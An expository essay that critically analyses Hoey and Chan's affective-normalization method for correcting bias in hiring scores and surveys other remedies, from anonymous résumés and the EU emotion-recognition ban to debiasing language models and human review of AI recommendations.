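Suppose a company hires 10% of a certain kind of applicant and 60% of those hires succeed. Then 6% of the applicants are hired and succeed, and dividing 6% by 10% gives 60%. Hoey and Chan assume that the first factor on the right side of the equation does not depend on race or any other protected attribute, so that all the bias is in the second.

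That reasoning is sound, but it does not quite fit their hiring example. The example begins with the 60% chance that someone who gets the job will succeed, which does not include the chance of being hired. Dividing that figure by a tendency to hire makes sense only if the tendency has already influenced people's estimates of success. Hoey, Chan and colleagues (2022) make this assumption explicit in *The Use of Non-epistemic Values to Account for Bias*, where they treat a learned estimate as the product of two factors, one based on evidence and one for how people would treat the applicant if they ignored the outcome.

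This may be roughly true, since a manager who feels uneasy about someone will probably also predict that they will perform worse. But neither paper tests this psychological claim. Researchers could test it by asking people both how they feel about applicants and how well they expect them to perform, using applicants whose later performance is on record.

### The hiring example

The example has a favored and a disfavored group, and applicants in each have either a graduate or an undergraduate degree. Hoey and Chan made up the original estimates of success. They also chose by hand the label a biased population would attach to each kind of applicant, assuming that a negative stereotype leads people to see the disfavored group as criminals and delinquents.

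| Applicant | Label | Original estimate | Deflection if hired | Deflection if fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favored, graduate degree | Saleslady | 0.90 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Favored, undergraduate degree | Student | 0.70 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Disfavored, graduate degree | Criminal | 0.60 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Disfavored, undergraduate degree | Delinquent | 0.30 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

The first version of the calculation sets *a* to 1 and does not use the firing column. The tendency to hire a favored graduate is e^(−1.1), or 0.33, and the method sets the opposite tendency to 0.67. Dividing by these tendencies gives 0.9 / 0.33 = 2.70 for success and 0.1 / 0.67 = 0.15 for failure, so the corrected estimate is 2.70 / (2.70 + 0.15) = 0.95.

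The second version replaces the 0.67 with a tendency based on the event "manager fires applicant." It is easiest to follow in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Dividing both chances by their tendencies gives

corrected odds = original odds × e^(a × (hire deflection − fire deflection))

For disfavored graduates, the original odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and the difference in deflection is 4.1 − 2.5 = 1.6. With *a* = 0.35, the odds become 1.5 × e^0.56 = 2.63, which is a probability of 0.72. The table gives the results of both versions.

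| Applicant | Original | First version (a = 1) | Second version (a = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favored, graduate degree | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Favored, undergraduate degree | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Disfavored, graduate degree | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Disfavored, undergraduate degree | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.38 |

(The published figures for graduates in the second version are 0.81 and 0.73, probably because the authors used unrounded deflections.)

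In the first version, the disfavored group overtakes the favored one at both levels of education. The average estimate also rises from 0.63 to 0.92, so the corrected numbers can't be used to forecast how many people will succeed and could at most provide a ranking.

The second version removes the gap between undergraduates, but mostly by lowering the favored ones from 0.70 to 0.38. The disfavored ones gain only 0.08. This happens because people find it very jarring for a manager to fire a student (the 4.9 in the firing column), and the method treats that reaction as favoritism and marks students down.

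That number is doubtful evidence of favoritism in hiring. Hoey and colleagues used "fire" only because the survey did not include "not hire." Turning down a student is an ordinary event, whereas firing one takes away a job. If "not hire" had a deflection of 2.0, the corrected estimate for favored undergraduates would be 0.63 instead of 0.38.

The correction also changes the apparent effect of education, the one thing it was supposed to leave alone. In the favored group, graduates' odds of success were 3.9 times those of undergraduates before the correction and 7.2 times after it. This happens because "saleslady" and "student" have different deflections, and the formula removes the effect of the whole label, not just the part that comes from group membership.

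Hoey and colleagues mainly want to use the method for shortlists, which employers often draw up quickly and without much justification. In their illustration, the employer rejects 90% of applicants at this stage. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the top 10% before the correction consists entirely of favored graduates. The second version doesn't change this, because favored graduates still score 0.82 and disfavored graduates 0.72. With the first version, the top 10% consists entirely of disfavored graduates. The second version would have some benefit on a larger shortlist, since it moves disfavored graduates ahead of favored undergraduates.

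### Choosing the scale

Nothing in affect control theory says what *a* should be in a hiring decision. To choose it, the authors calculated two quantities for a range of values: how much the corrected estimates differed between groups, and how far they had moved from the original estimates. They combined the two and read the best compromise, 0.35, off a graph. A different way of measuring these distances gave 0.6, with corrected estimates that put the disfavored group ahead, by 0.78 to 0.75 for graduates and 0.41 to 0.26 for undergraduates. (Those figures fit a scale of about 0.5 better, but the formula produces the same reversal at 0.6.)

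Because the authors chose the scale partly to make the groups more equal, that equality can't confirm that they removed a bias. If the original estimates of 0.9 and 0.6 had been perfectly accurate, the same calculation would have closed the gap just as much. Whenever people's feelings favor the group with the higher estimate, some value of *a* will close the gap. In the example, the undergraduate pair becomes equal at a scale of about 0.35 and the graduate pair at about 0.50, so no single value makes both pairs equal.

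Correcting for bias by the wrong amount can create a bias in the other direction. Suppose applicants from both groups have true odds of success of 1.5, or a 60% chance. Prejudice halves the estimated odds for one group to 0.75, or a 43% chance. The table shows what happens if the employer estimates the size of the bias correctly, too low or too high.

| Estimated bias | Corrected odds | Corrected chance of success |
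|---|---|---|
| Odds reduced by a factor of 1.5 | 1.125 | 53% |
| Odds reduced by a factor of 2 (correct) | 1.5 | 60% |
| Odds reduced by a factor of 3 | 2.25 | 69% |

In the last row, the group that people underrated is now overrated, by about half as much. An employer who doesn't know the true odds can't tell from the corrected figures which of these has happened. Small errors in the survey can also have large effects, because the formula is exponential. At *a* = 1, a one-point error in a deflection changes the odds by a factor of 2.7.

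Evidence from outside the calculation could give a better value for the scale, *a*. In the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, for example, the odds of a contact were about 1.12 times as high for white names as for Black ones. An employer with a similar result could choose the *a* that turns the difference in deflection into a factor of 1.12. But the employer would already know the size of the bias and could correct for it directly, without the survey. The survey would then be useful mainly for groups whose treatment nobody has tested.

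Hoey and Chan's second example, about advertising, shows another problem with judging the method by how much it narrows a gap. A company shows an offer with better terms to 90% of people with good credit and 10% of people with bad credit. It doesn't know who belongs to a minority group, but few members of that group have good credit, so 74% of the majority and 26% of the minority see the offer. The correction uses labels such as "victim" for majority customers with bad credit and "loafer" for minority ones. After the correction, 44% of the majority and 15% of the minority see the offer, so the gap is narrower but both groups see the offer less often.

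The gap fell from 48 percentage points to 29. But the minority's rate was 0.35 times the majority's before the correction and 0.34 times afterward, so an auditor who calculated the impact ratio would find no improvement. The gap narrowed because far fewer people in either group saw the better offer. The authors acknowledge that if *a* were large enough and the company's interests were ignored, the method would end up showing the better offer to nobody.

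### When the feeling is evidence

The method assumes that the feelings it removes contain no evidence about who will succeed. Hoey and colleagues try to ensure this by measuring how people feel about hiring someone without telling them what the job is. They define bias as any difference between two applicants that remains when people ignore the outcome.

The dog-training example works only if the survey leaves out the job. Hoey and Chan considered only how people feel about turning away applicants who fear dogs, but the formula also includes the deflection for hiring them. If the survey mentioned the job, people would find it absurd to hire a dog trainer who fears dogs. The deflection would be high, and the method would raise that applicant's estimate because they are unsuitable. The problem mostly goes away if the survey asks only about a manager hiring a person who is afraid of dogs.

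The difficulty remains for qualities that matter in almost every job. People would feel uneasy, with good reason, about hiring someone who had embezzled from three employers, whatever the position, yet the definition counts their unease as bias. The label "criminal" in the hiring example raises the same difficulty. The unease it produces should not affect the decision if people attach the label because of race, but some of it should if the applicant was recently convicted of stealing from customers. The deflection is 4.1 in both cases, so the formula cannot distinguish them.

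There is a good case that employers should give people with convictions a chance anyway, but it rests on fairness and doesn't show that a conviction carries no information.

### Whose feelings, and about which words

The correction also requires survey respondents to share the feelings of the people who made the biased estimates. Undergraduates in Indiana two decades ago may not have felt the way a hiring committee does today. If the committee is less prejudiced than the students were, the method will correct for more bias than the committee has. Hoey and colleagues list this among the main limitations of their work.

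They also warn about words that people disagree about. If half of a population rates a word at 3 and the other half at −3, the average is a neutral 0, which describes nobody's feelings. Politics is one likely source of such disagreement. *They Saw an Arrest* notes that political affiliation affects how people understand events, and tests where the differences arise. Democrats and Republicans might use different labels for the people in an event, feel differently about the same labels, or form different impressions after the event. Members of a hiring committee could differ in the same three ways, and each difference would need a different correction.

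Surveys have a further weakness when the subject is race, because people may hide feelings they consider shameful. Hoey and colleagues assume that respondents answer anonymously and honestly. Rating single words may help a little, since someone who rates "delinquent" doesn't have to say which applicants the word brings to mind. But researchers then have to get that information from another source.

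This is probably the weakest part of the method in practice, because the labels determine the whole correction. Swapping the disfavored group's two labels, so that graduates are "delinquents" and undergraduates are "criminals," changes the corrected estimates in the second version from 0.72 and 0.38 to 0.68 and 0.43, which would rank disfavored undergraduates above favored ones. If people saw the disfavored graduates as salesladies, the method would treat them like favored graduates and lower their estimate instead of raising it.

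Milder reactions are even harder to label. The sales manager in the earlier example felt slightly less at ease with a dark-skinned applicant but did not think of her as a criminal. The judges in Mecklenburg County jailed heavy-faced defendants less often, and nobody had a name for that feature until Ludwig and Mullainathan found it. A dictionary of ratings for words like "saleslady" can't help in such cases. A survey could ask people to rate photographs directly, but the equations that predict impressions would then need testing with photographs too.

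Hoey and Chan suggest extracting labels and feelings automatically from text such as company emails and meeting minutes. They point to research on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on how people use them. A company could in principle learn from its own messages what its managers associate with certain kinds of applicants. Ideally, Hoey and colleagues would measure feelings about each candidate this way. They consider their approach less invasive than personality tests because it measures the beliefs of a group. That is true of a survey about words, but less true of software that reads what managers write about candidates.

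The authors want employers to use the results only as information. In one example, the corrected ranking puts a Black candidate slightly ahead of a white candidate with the same education. The committee may still choose the white candidate, but it must cite something the model did not consider, such as community service. This safeguard is sensible because it makes people give a reason while leaving room for evidence the model lacks. It may not be enough under US law, though, because a correction that depends on how people feel about a racial group could fall under Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores by race.

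### Groups within groups

Hoey and Chan argue that their method could help with intersectional groups, such as Black women, who may face a disadvantage that neither race nor sex alone explains. They give the example of an employer with one policy that favors Black applicants and another that favors women. Because of sexism, the first may mostly help Black men, and because of racism, the second may mostly help white women. Black women could then lose out under both policies, even though each was supposed to help them. Voting rights in Canada followed a similar pattern. Women over 21 gained the federal vote in 1918, but Asian women did not gain it until 1948 and Aboriginal women until 1960.

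An auditor who wants to check every combination of traits soon runs into a difficulty. Someone can always divide the applicants more finely and find a smaller group that does worse, and there is no obvious point at which to stop. In outline, the authors' answer is:

1. Members of a subgroup complain that a system disadvantages them.
2. Researchers measure how the relevant population feels about hiring members of that subgroup.
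3. They compare the result with feelings about the larger group to which the subgroup belongs.
4. If the feelings differ substantially, the method treats the subgroup separately and raises its estimates.
5. If they don't, the method makes no further division.

This method can capture differences that categories chosen in advance might miss. For example, the legal categories for race do not include skin tone, but people surveyed might feel differently about hiring darker-skinned and lighter-skinned members of the same group. The method would then treat the two separately even if no law required it.

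However, step 5 assumes that a system harms a subgroup only when people feel differently about that subgroup. The authors' motivating example contradicts this. They cite commercial software that misjudged the gender of up to 34.7% of dark-skinned women but only 0.8% of white men, and say their method would have revealed the bias immediately. They attribute the errors to training data with too few women who were not white. Such a shortage can cause errors whether or not anyone feels uneasy about the people missing from the data. Counting the errors for each group revealed the problem, which a survey of feelings would not have done.

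The stopping point also depends on the size of the survey. Only a large difference in feeling will stand out from chance with 50 respondents, but tiny differences will with 50,000, so the division into smaller groups could continue much further. Someone still has to decide how large a difference is worth correcting. According to the paper, the method does not provably solve the problem of intersectional groups, and some decisions will need adjusting by policy to respect constitutional and human rights.

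### Do surveyed feelings predict hiring?

Neither paper used real hiring data. Hoey presented the shortlist proposal again in a 2023 talk, *Sentiments and Bias in Automated Decision Making*. Nobody seems to have tested the whole method on employers' decisions, but later research is relevant to parts of it.

The closest test is *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates* (Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected results from 21 North American experiments in which employers had been sent matched résumés. They asked 787 other people to rate the names and other signals on those résumés for warmth (how good the person's intentions seem) and competence (how able the person seems to act on them). Affect control theory uses different ratings, but the study addresses a similar question, whether one group's impressions can predict another group's decisions.

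In the eight experiments with suitable data, employers called back applicants more often when raters had a better overall impression of their names (correlation 0.33). Impressions therefore explained about 11% of the variation in callbacks between names. The true relationship may be stronger, because the callback rate for a single name partly reflects chance.

The results also varied widely between experiments. Gallo and colleagues estimate that the correlation in a new study could be anywhere from −0.40 to 0.81. For signals other than names, such as sexuality or parenthood, better impressions sometimes went with more callbacks and sometimes with fewer. A correction based on surveyed feelings would therefore help in some settings and hurt in others, and an employer might not know which to expect.

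Two other findings pose problems for affective normalization. First, ratings of Black and white names differed by only 2 to 7 points on a 100-point scale, although Black names received about 20% fewer callbacks. Either small differences in feeling have large effects, the raters did not report everything they felt, or something else caused much of the callback gap.

The second is that warmth and competence were closely correlated (0.78). Warmth is mostly a feeling about a person, while competence is closer to a belief about how the person will perform. The method has to measure the feeling separately from the belief, but people don't seem to keep the two apart when they rate names.

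Researchers could use these experiments to test the method directly. The résumés were equivalent, so the rational component should be about the same for every name, and a successful correction should make the callback rates more equal. Researchers could measure the deflection for hiring someone with each name, choose the scale using half of the names, and apply the correction to the other half. If the callback rates in the second half did not become more equal, the method would have failed under nearly ideal conditions.

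### Estimating feelings with language models

Surveys are slow, so a language model that could rate words as people do would make the method faster. In *Affective connotations according to LLMs*, Combs, Dametto, Hoey and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing ratings of identities, behaviors and other words from GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 with human ratings from the United States, France and Germany. The models' ratings correlated strongly with the human ratings but tended to be too extreme.

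*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) found a similar pattern when 14 models and a group of people rated the same short profiles of employees. In one version of the test, the models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with people's, but the models rated the least likable employees about half a point lower than people did.

Affective normalization squares the differences and then puts them in an exponent, so exaggeration distorts the correction. It would be harmless if researchers only wanted to rank words. If a model stretches every difference by 30%, deflections rise by 69%. In the second version of the hiring example, the correction would then reduce the gap in odds between the two groups of graduates by a factor of 8.4 instead of 3.5. The original gap was a factor of 6, so the disfavored group would end up ahead. A lower scale would fix this if the model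 exaggerated everything equally, but not if it exaggerated some labels more than others.

Asking a model to judge whole events looks less promising. Tak (2025), in *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)*, describes a test with nearly 26,000 artificial events. For most of the models, impressions depended mainly on who the actor was and little on what the actor did. *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions*, the paper that Tak summarizes, reports that the person acted on also made little difference.

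In a hiring decision, the manager is the actor and the applicant is the person acted on. A deflection based on these models' impressions would hardly change from one applicant to the next, so it could not correct a bias against any of them. It would be better for researchers to have a model rate the individual words and then apply the equations estimated from human answers. The test mainly used versions of Llama 3, with GPT-4 for comparison, and current models may do better.

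If a model made the biased estimates, the relevant reaction may be the model's own rather than a surveyed population's. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) found that language models gave inconsistent answers when asked for their impressions of the people who wrote to them, but that those impressions could be recovered more consistently from the models' internal representations. An employer that buys hiring software usually has no access to these representations, so its vendor would have to make the measurement.

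## Other ways to reduce the influence of appearance

Affective normalization is meant to correct a score after people's feelings have influenced it. Employers and developers can also act earlier, by hiding the applicant's appearance, removing information about race from the model or training it on something other than quick ratings. They can adjust the model's results or change what people do before and after it scores an applicant. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, and one of the simplest made things worse for the people it was supposed to help.

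### Anonymous applications

France passed a law in 2006 requiring employers to remove names and addresses from job applications, but never enforced it. In 2009, the government instead let employers volunteer for a trial run by the public employment service. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) found that anonymity made these employers less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

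J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by a research network that runs randomized trials, describes how the employment service invited firms with more than 50 employees to take part, and 62% accepted. The service then randomly chose which of their job postings would receive anonymous résumés, without the name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status or number of children. The interview rate for minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points lower than for other candidates when résumés were ordinary, and 13 points lower when they were anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points.

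Behaghel and his coauthors suggest two reasons. The firms that volunteered had been interviewing and hiring more minority candidates than the firms that declined, so there was less discrimination for anonymity to prevent. These firms also seem to have given less weight to interruptions in a candidate's work history when they knew that the candidate belonged to a minority, perhaps because they knew that such candidates have more trouble finding work. An anonymous résumé still showed the interruptions but hid the candidate's minority status, so removing names took away useful information along with any reaction to the names. The government abandoned the policy in 2015.

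A trial in Finland went better. In 2020, the City of Helsinki made applications anonymous for 13 job titles, and individual managers could not choose whether to take part. Managers received summaries without names, addresses, ages, language skills or schools, and saw the full application only after choosing whom to interview. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023) estimates that this closed the hiring gap between applicants with foreign and Finnish names, and finds no effect on how long new employees stayed or how much they earned.

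IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* notes a common worry that anonymity only postpones discrimination until the interview. That seems to have happened in an earlier Swedish trial, where immigrants got more interviews but not more jobs. In Helsinki, the benefit extended to the hiring decision, but the pilot covered only 99 openings and 62 hires. About 7% of the city's applicants had foreign-sounding first names, so hiring them in proportion would mean about four people. A few different decisions could have changed the estimate a lot, and the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect on pay or length of stay.

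When Helsinki later let managers choose whether to use anonymous applications, their personal characteristics began to predict who used them. Kanninen and his coauthors think such self-selection could explain why the French results were so different, though their data don't show whether the managers who opted in discriminated less. If they did, a voluntary policy would mostly miss the managers who discriminate more.

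Anonymity can also change who applies. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with a simulated labor market, in which hiding gender and age made people who did not fit the stereotype for a coding job more likely to apply. In Helsinki, advertising the anonymous hiring policy attracted more applicants. The share of women rose, but the share of applicants with foreign-sounding names fell.

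Removing names may do less when a model scores the applications. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had nine language models score about 10,000 real applications after removing names, locations and contact details. Each model's lowest impact ratio for any racial group was between 0.64 and 0.81. The lowest-scoring group was sometimes one an auditor might not expect. With GPT-4o, the ratio was 0.77 for Native American applicants and 0.86 for Black applicants, both compared with Asian applicants.

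These ratios do not show that the models inferred anyone's race. The groups may have differed in experience, and the figures pool many jobs, which can create a disparity that exists in none of them. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing product. Still, an employer can't assume that removing names will make scores equal.

HireVue applied the same remedy to video when it stopped analyzing faces, though raters' reactions could remain in its training data.

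### The EU ban on inferring emotions

The European Union bans the use of AI to infer job applicants' emotions from their faces. Its AI Act forbids selling or using AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces or schools from biometric data, such as a face or voice, except for medical or safety purposes. Lawmakers cited doubts about whether such systems work and the weak position of workers and students.

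The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply the EU's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace to hiring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The ban binds employers that use a system as well as vendors, and it applies from recruitment to dismissal (Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). An employer in the EU therefore can't use software to infer from an applicant's face whether they are nervous or enthusiastic.

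The ban still allows software to infer emotions from written text, so a model could judge enthusiasm from a transcript. It also allows software to detect a smile, as long as the software doesn't use the smile to infer an emotion. A model that estimates personality or "hireability" directly from a face also seems to fall outside the ban unless it infers emotions in the process, and such a model could still react to skin tone.

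The ban has applied since February 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's prohibitions on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The EU has postponed its rules for certain "high-risk" systems, including many hiring tools, until December 2027. Until then, data protection and discrimination law matter more than the AI Act for vendors of face-based personality scores.

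### Removing race from what the model learns

If an employer wants to keep the video or the full résumé, a developer can try to remove the information about race after the model receives it. In 2020, Alejandro Peña and colleagues built FairCVtest to demonstrate the problem and this remedy. They made up 24,000 résumés, attached a photograph of a real face to each and calculated a score from qualifications such as education and experience. They then lowered the scores of one gender or of certain ethnic groups.

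A neural network trained on the lowered scores received the qualifications and a numerical description of the face, but no field for gender or ethnicity. It reproduced the penalties anyway because it could infer both traits from the description. The researchers then adjusted the descriptions to discard gender and ethnicity but keep what identifies a person, and most of the bias disappeared.

FairCVtest is an easy case because the correct scores were known and did not depend on the face, so discarding part of the face removed nothing needed for scoring. It also uses only three broad ethnic groups. A method that hides which group a face belongs to might still leave differences in skin tone within each group.

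*Adversarial training* is a common way to remove such information. The developer trains two models together. The first scores applicants, and the second, called the adversary, tries to guess each applicant's race from the first model's internal numbers. Training pushes the scoring model to reduce

scoring error − λ × adversary's error

The minus sign means that the scoring model does better when the adversary does worse. A larger λ puts more emphasis on hiding race and less on matching the ratings. If training succeeds, the adversary can do no better than guess.

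Adversarial training can seem to remove a trait that the model still encodes. In 2018, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg used it to hide writers' traits, such as race and gender, in a model that processed tweets. By the end of training, the adversary could guess the traits only at close to chance, but a new classifier trained afterward on the same internal numbers recovered them much more accurately. Developers should therefore test with a new classifier, though another might still recover the trait if that one fails.

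Deleting race can also shift a penalty onto other inputs. Suppose every applicant has a record worth 8, and raters give light-skinned applicants an 8 and dark-skinned applicants a 6. Half of the applicants live in the north of a city, where 80% are dark-skinned, and half in the south, where 20% are. A model that receives the neighborhood but not skin tone will predict

north: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4

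south: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6

Dark-skinned applicants from the south now face a smaller penalty than before, but light-skinned applicants from the north face a larger one, and neighborhood now carries a separate penalty.

Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a way to avoid this in 2011. The developer includes the sensitive trait during training, so the model attributes the 2 points to skin tone and none to the neighborhood. When scoring applicants, the developer enters the average skin tone for everyone. They all then get a 7, which is too low, but they are ranked correctly. The method requires a record of the trait, which employers seldom have for skin tone.

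### Neutralizing race inside a language model

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried something similar on language models that were already trained. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. The researchers edited those numbers while the model read a résumé:

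1. They gave the model short made-up texts about Black and white people, and averaged its numbers for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, with an adjustment for how much each number normally varies. The result is a direction that separates the two groups.
3. They found the midpoint between the groups along that direction.
4. When the model read a real résumé, they moved its numbers to the midpoint and left everything unrelated to that direction unchanged.

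They did the same for gender. For a single direction, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is the model's list of numbers, u is the direction, v·u measures how far v lies along it and b is the midpoint. If the white average lies at 3 and the Black average at 1, then b is 2. A résumé at 1.2 and another at 3.1 would both move to 2.

The models needed this because simpler instructions had failed. In basic tests, telling a model not to discriminate kept the differences between groups small. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, even with the instructions against bias still in place. Mistral Small's racial gap, for example, rose from 2 points to 11. All the gaps favored Black candidates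 over white candidates and women over men. The pattern persisted after the researchers removed phrases about diversity from one company's description.

Editing the numbers reduced the gaps to below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the researchers removed names and signaled race through a college, such as Howard or Georgetown. This is encouraging because the directions came from texts that did not use colleges to signal race. The researchers acknowledge that colleges can signal other things too, but a correction aimed at race would probably not have worked so well if the models had been reacting only to prestige.

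The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. Neither figure measures whether the model still picked the better candidates, which would matter most to an employer.

Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier method by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan that removed about half of the racial bias in two smaller models but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. The newer method worked more consistently across prompts, but it requires access to the model's internal numbers. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet would need the vendor to apply it.

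The experiments also used only text and compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. To neutralize a vision-language model's reaction to skin tone, a developer would have to find a direction for it using pictures that differ only in skin tone, which are hard to make. Reactions to grooming or a heavy face would need their own directions, and a developer can look for these only after someone has noticed the reactions.

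### Training on a better outcome

Removing race would matter less if the training data contained no reaction to it. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed how much the choice of outcome to predict can matter, using software that US health systems relied on to select patients for extra care. The software did not receive patients' race, but it predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for how sick patients were. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated how much care Black patients needed. When the researchers and the developer changed the software to predict a combination of cost and health, the disparity fell by 84%.

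An employer can make a similar change by replacing interviewers' ratings with sales figures, work samples or skills test results. If it still needs ratings, it can have raters work from transcripts instead of video so they can't react to a face. Slower, more careful ratings might also help, but the experiments by Agan and colleagues give only weak evidence that rushing makes choices more biased.

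Because performance records leave out everyone the employer rejected, a model will know little about groups from which the employer rarely hired. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman studied a way to fill that gap using data from a Fortune 500 company. Their algorithm gives extra credit to applicants whose prospects are uncertain:

score = predicted success + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of success of 60%, give or take 2 points, and another has 55%, give or take 10. If the company adds the uncertainty to each prediction as a bonus, the first applicant scores 62 and the second 65. The company interviews the second applicant and learns something about similar people, so the next similar applicant gets a smaller bonus.

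The researchers estimated that this would improve the quality of the people interviewed and select more Black and Hispanic applicants than the company's recruiters did. An ordinary algorithm trained on past results also improved quality but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. "Quality" here meant how likely an applicant was to be hired after an interview. Interviewers' reactions to applicants could affect that likelihood, so the first approach improved the search for applicants but did not fully solve the problem of possible bias in the outcome.

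### Adjusting the model until the groups pass

A developer can also leave the data alone and penalize unequal results during training:

total penalty = prediction error + λ × (difference between the groups' average scores)²

With λ at 0, the model is trained only to match its training data. Raising λ brings the groups closer together, but the model then matches the data less closely. The developer can raise λ until the model passes the four-fifths rule.

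Whether the constraint makes the model less accurate depends on whether the ratings in the training data were right. Suppose a dark-skinned applicant's record is worth an 8 but the rater gave it a 6. A constrained model that correctly predicts 8 would appear to be off by 2 points. If the ratings were fair and one group had less relevant experience, the same constraint would introduce errors. Measured accuracy would fall in both cases, so the developer could not tell from the drop alone whether the constraint had removed a bias or added one.

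Anzenberg and colleagues argue that employers don't have to choose between accuracy and fairness. Eightfold's own model, with safeguards against bias, had a lowest racial impact ratio of 0.957. It also identified successful candidates better, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.77 for the best language models. But candidates counted as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview or a job offer, so the model may only have been better at predicting recruiters' decisions. The researchers also didn't test their model without its safeguards, so the comparison can't show how the safeguards affected its accuracy.

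A model can satisfy a constraint on the ratio by favoring traits that are irrelevant to the job. In 2018, Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley illustrated this with a made-up hiring process in which only experience mattered, and women had less of it on average. A model that knew people's sex during training, but not when scoring applicants, narrowed the gap by favoring long hair. This helped some men with long hair and hurt some women with short hair. The researchers argued that using sex openly would do less harm, but Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores is an obstacle to doing so.

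It is less clear whether US law allows developers to use race in training if the finished model never receives it as an input, and the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion has made that question more urgent.

A milder approach is to train many models and choose among those that are about equally accurate. Emily Black and colleagues argued in 2024 that such models often differ in how they treat groups, so a company can reduce a disparity with little or no loss of accuracy by looking for a fairer one. This seems like a sensible minimum, though it still measures accuracy against whatever outcome the company recorded.

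Constraining racial averages will not correct a reaction that does not show up in them, as when the sales manager selected 50 applicants from each group. A model could also satisfy such a constraint by selecting more lighter-skinned Black applicants.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a different constraint in 2016, which compares selection rates only among qualified people. This comparison would reveal the sales manager's bias only if the employer had a reliable record of who was qualified.

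### Changing the interview

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers rate each answer against a written standard. This makes it harder for interviewers to score a general impression. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalyzed decades of research and estimated that ratings from structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. The studies often measured performance by supervisors' ratings, so some of the correlation could come from interviewers and supervisors reacting to the same person in similar ways.

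Murray Barrick and colleagues found in 2009 that applicants' looks and efforts to impress had less influence on ratings in more structured interviews. An older analysis by Allen Huffcutt and Philip Roth found that interviewers rated Black and Hispanic applicants about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than white applicants on average, with smaller gaps in more structured interviews. Structure seems to weaken reactions to appearance and race but not eliminate them, probably because the interviewer still sees the applicant.

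An AI interviewer can ask the questions instead. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported an experiment with about 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned them to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer and 17% more likely to be working there a month later. Of those given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

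The AI's interviews also drew out more job-relevant information, and applicants reported gender discrimination about half as often. But the experiment did not measure reactions to race or skin tone. A voice interview hides the applicant's face whether a person or an AI conducts it, so an employer could get that benefit from a phone call. A recruiter who listens to the recording can still react to the applicant's accent.

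### Asking people to check the model

Most employers keep a person involved in decisions. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies let AI reject applicants without human review. The study tested whether a human reviewer would correct a biased AI recommendation.

In their experiment, 528 online participants screened résumés for 16 occupations. Each time, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and student or community organizations signaled race. The researchers wrote the AI recommendations themselves to control the bias. The table shows how often participants chose more white candidates than candidates from the other group.

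| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only white | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no clear preference for either group without a biased recommendation, but when they received one, they usually followed it, whichever group it favored. Even people who called the recommendations poor or unimportant often changed their choices.

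The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants had little reason to reject the AI's advice. They could use it to break ties, which is different from accepting a weak candidate over a strong one. The participants also weren't professional recruiters. But shortlists contain many near-ties, and a recruiter who always settles them as the AI suggests will pass on its bias.

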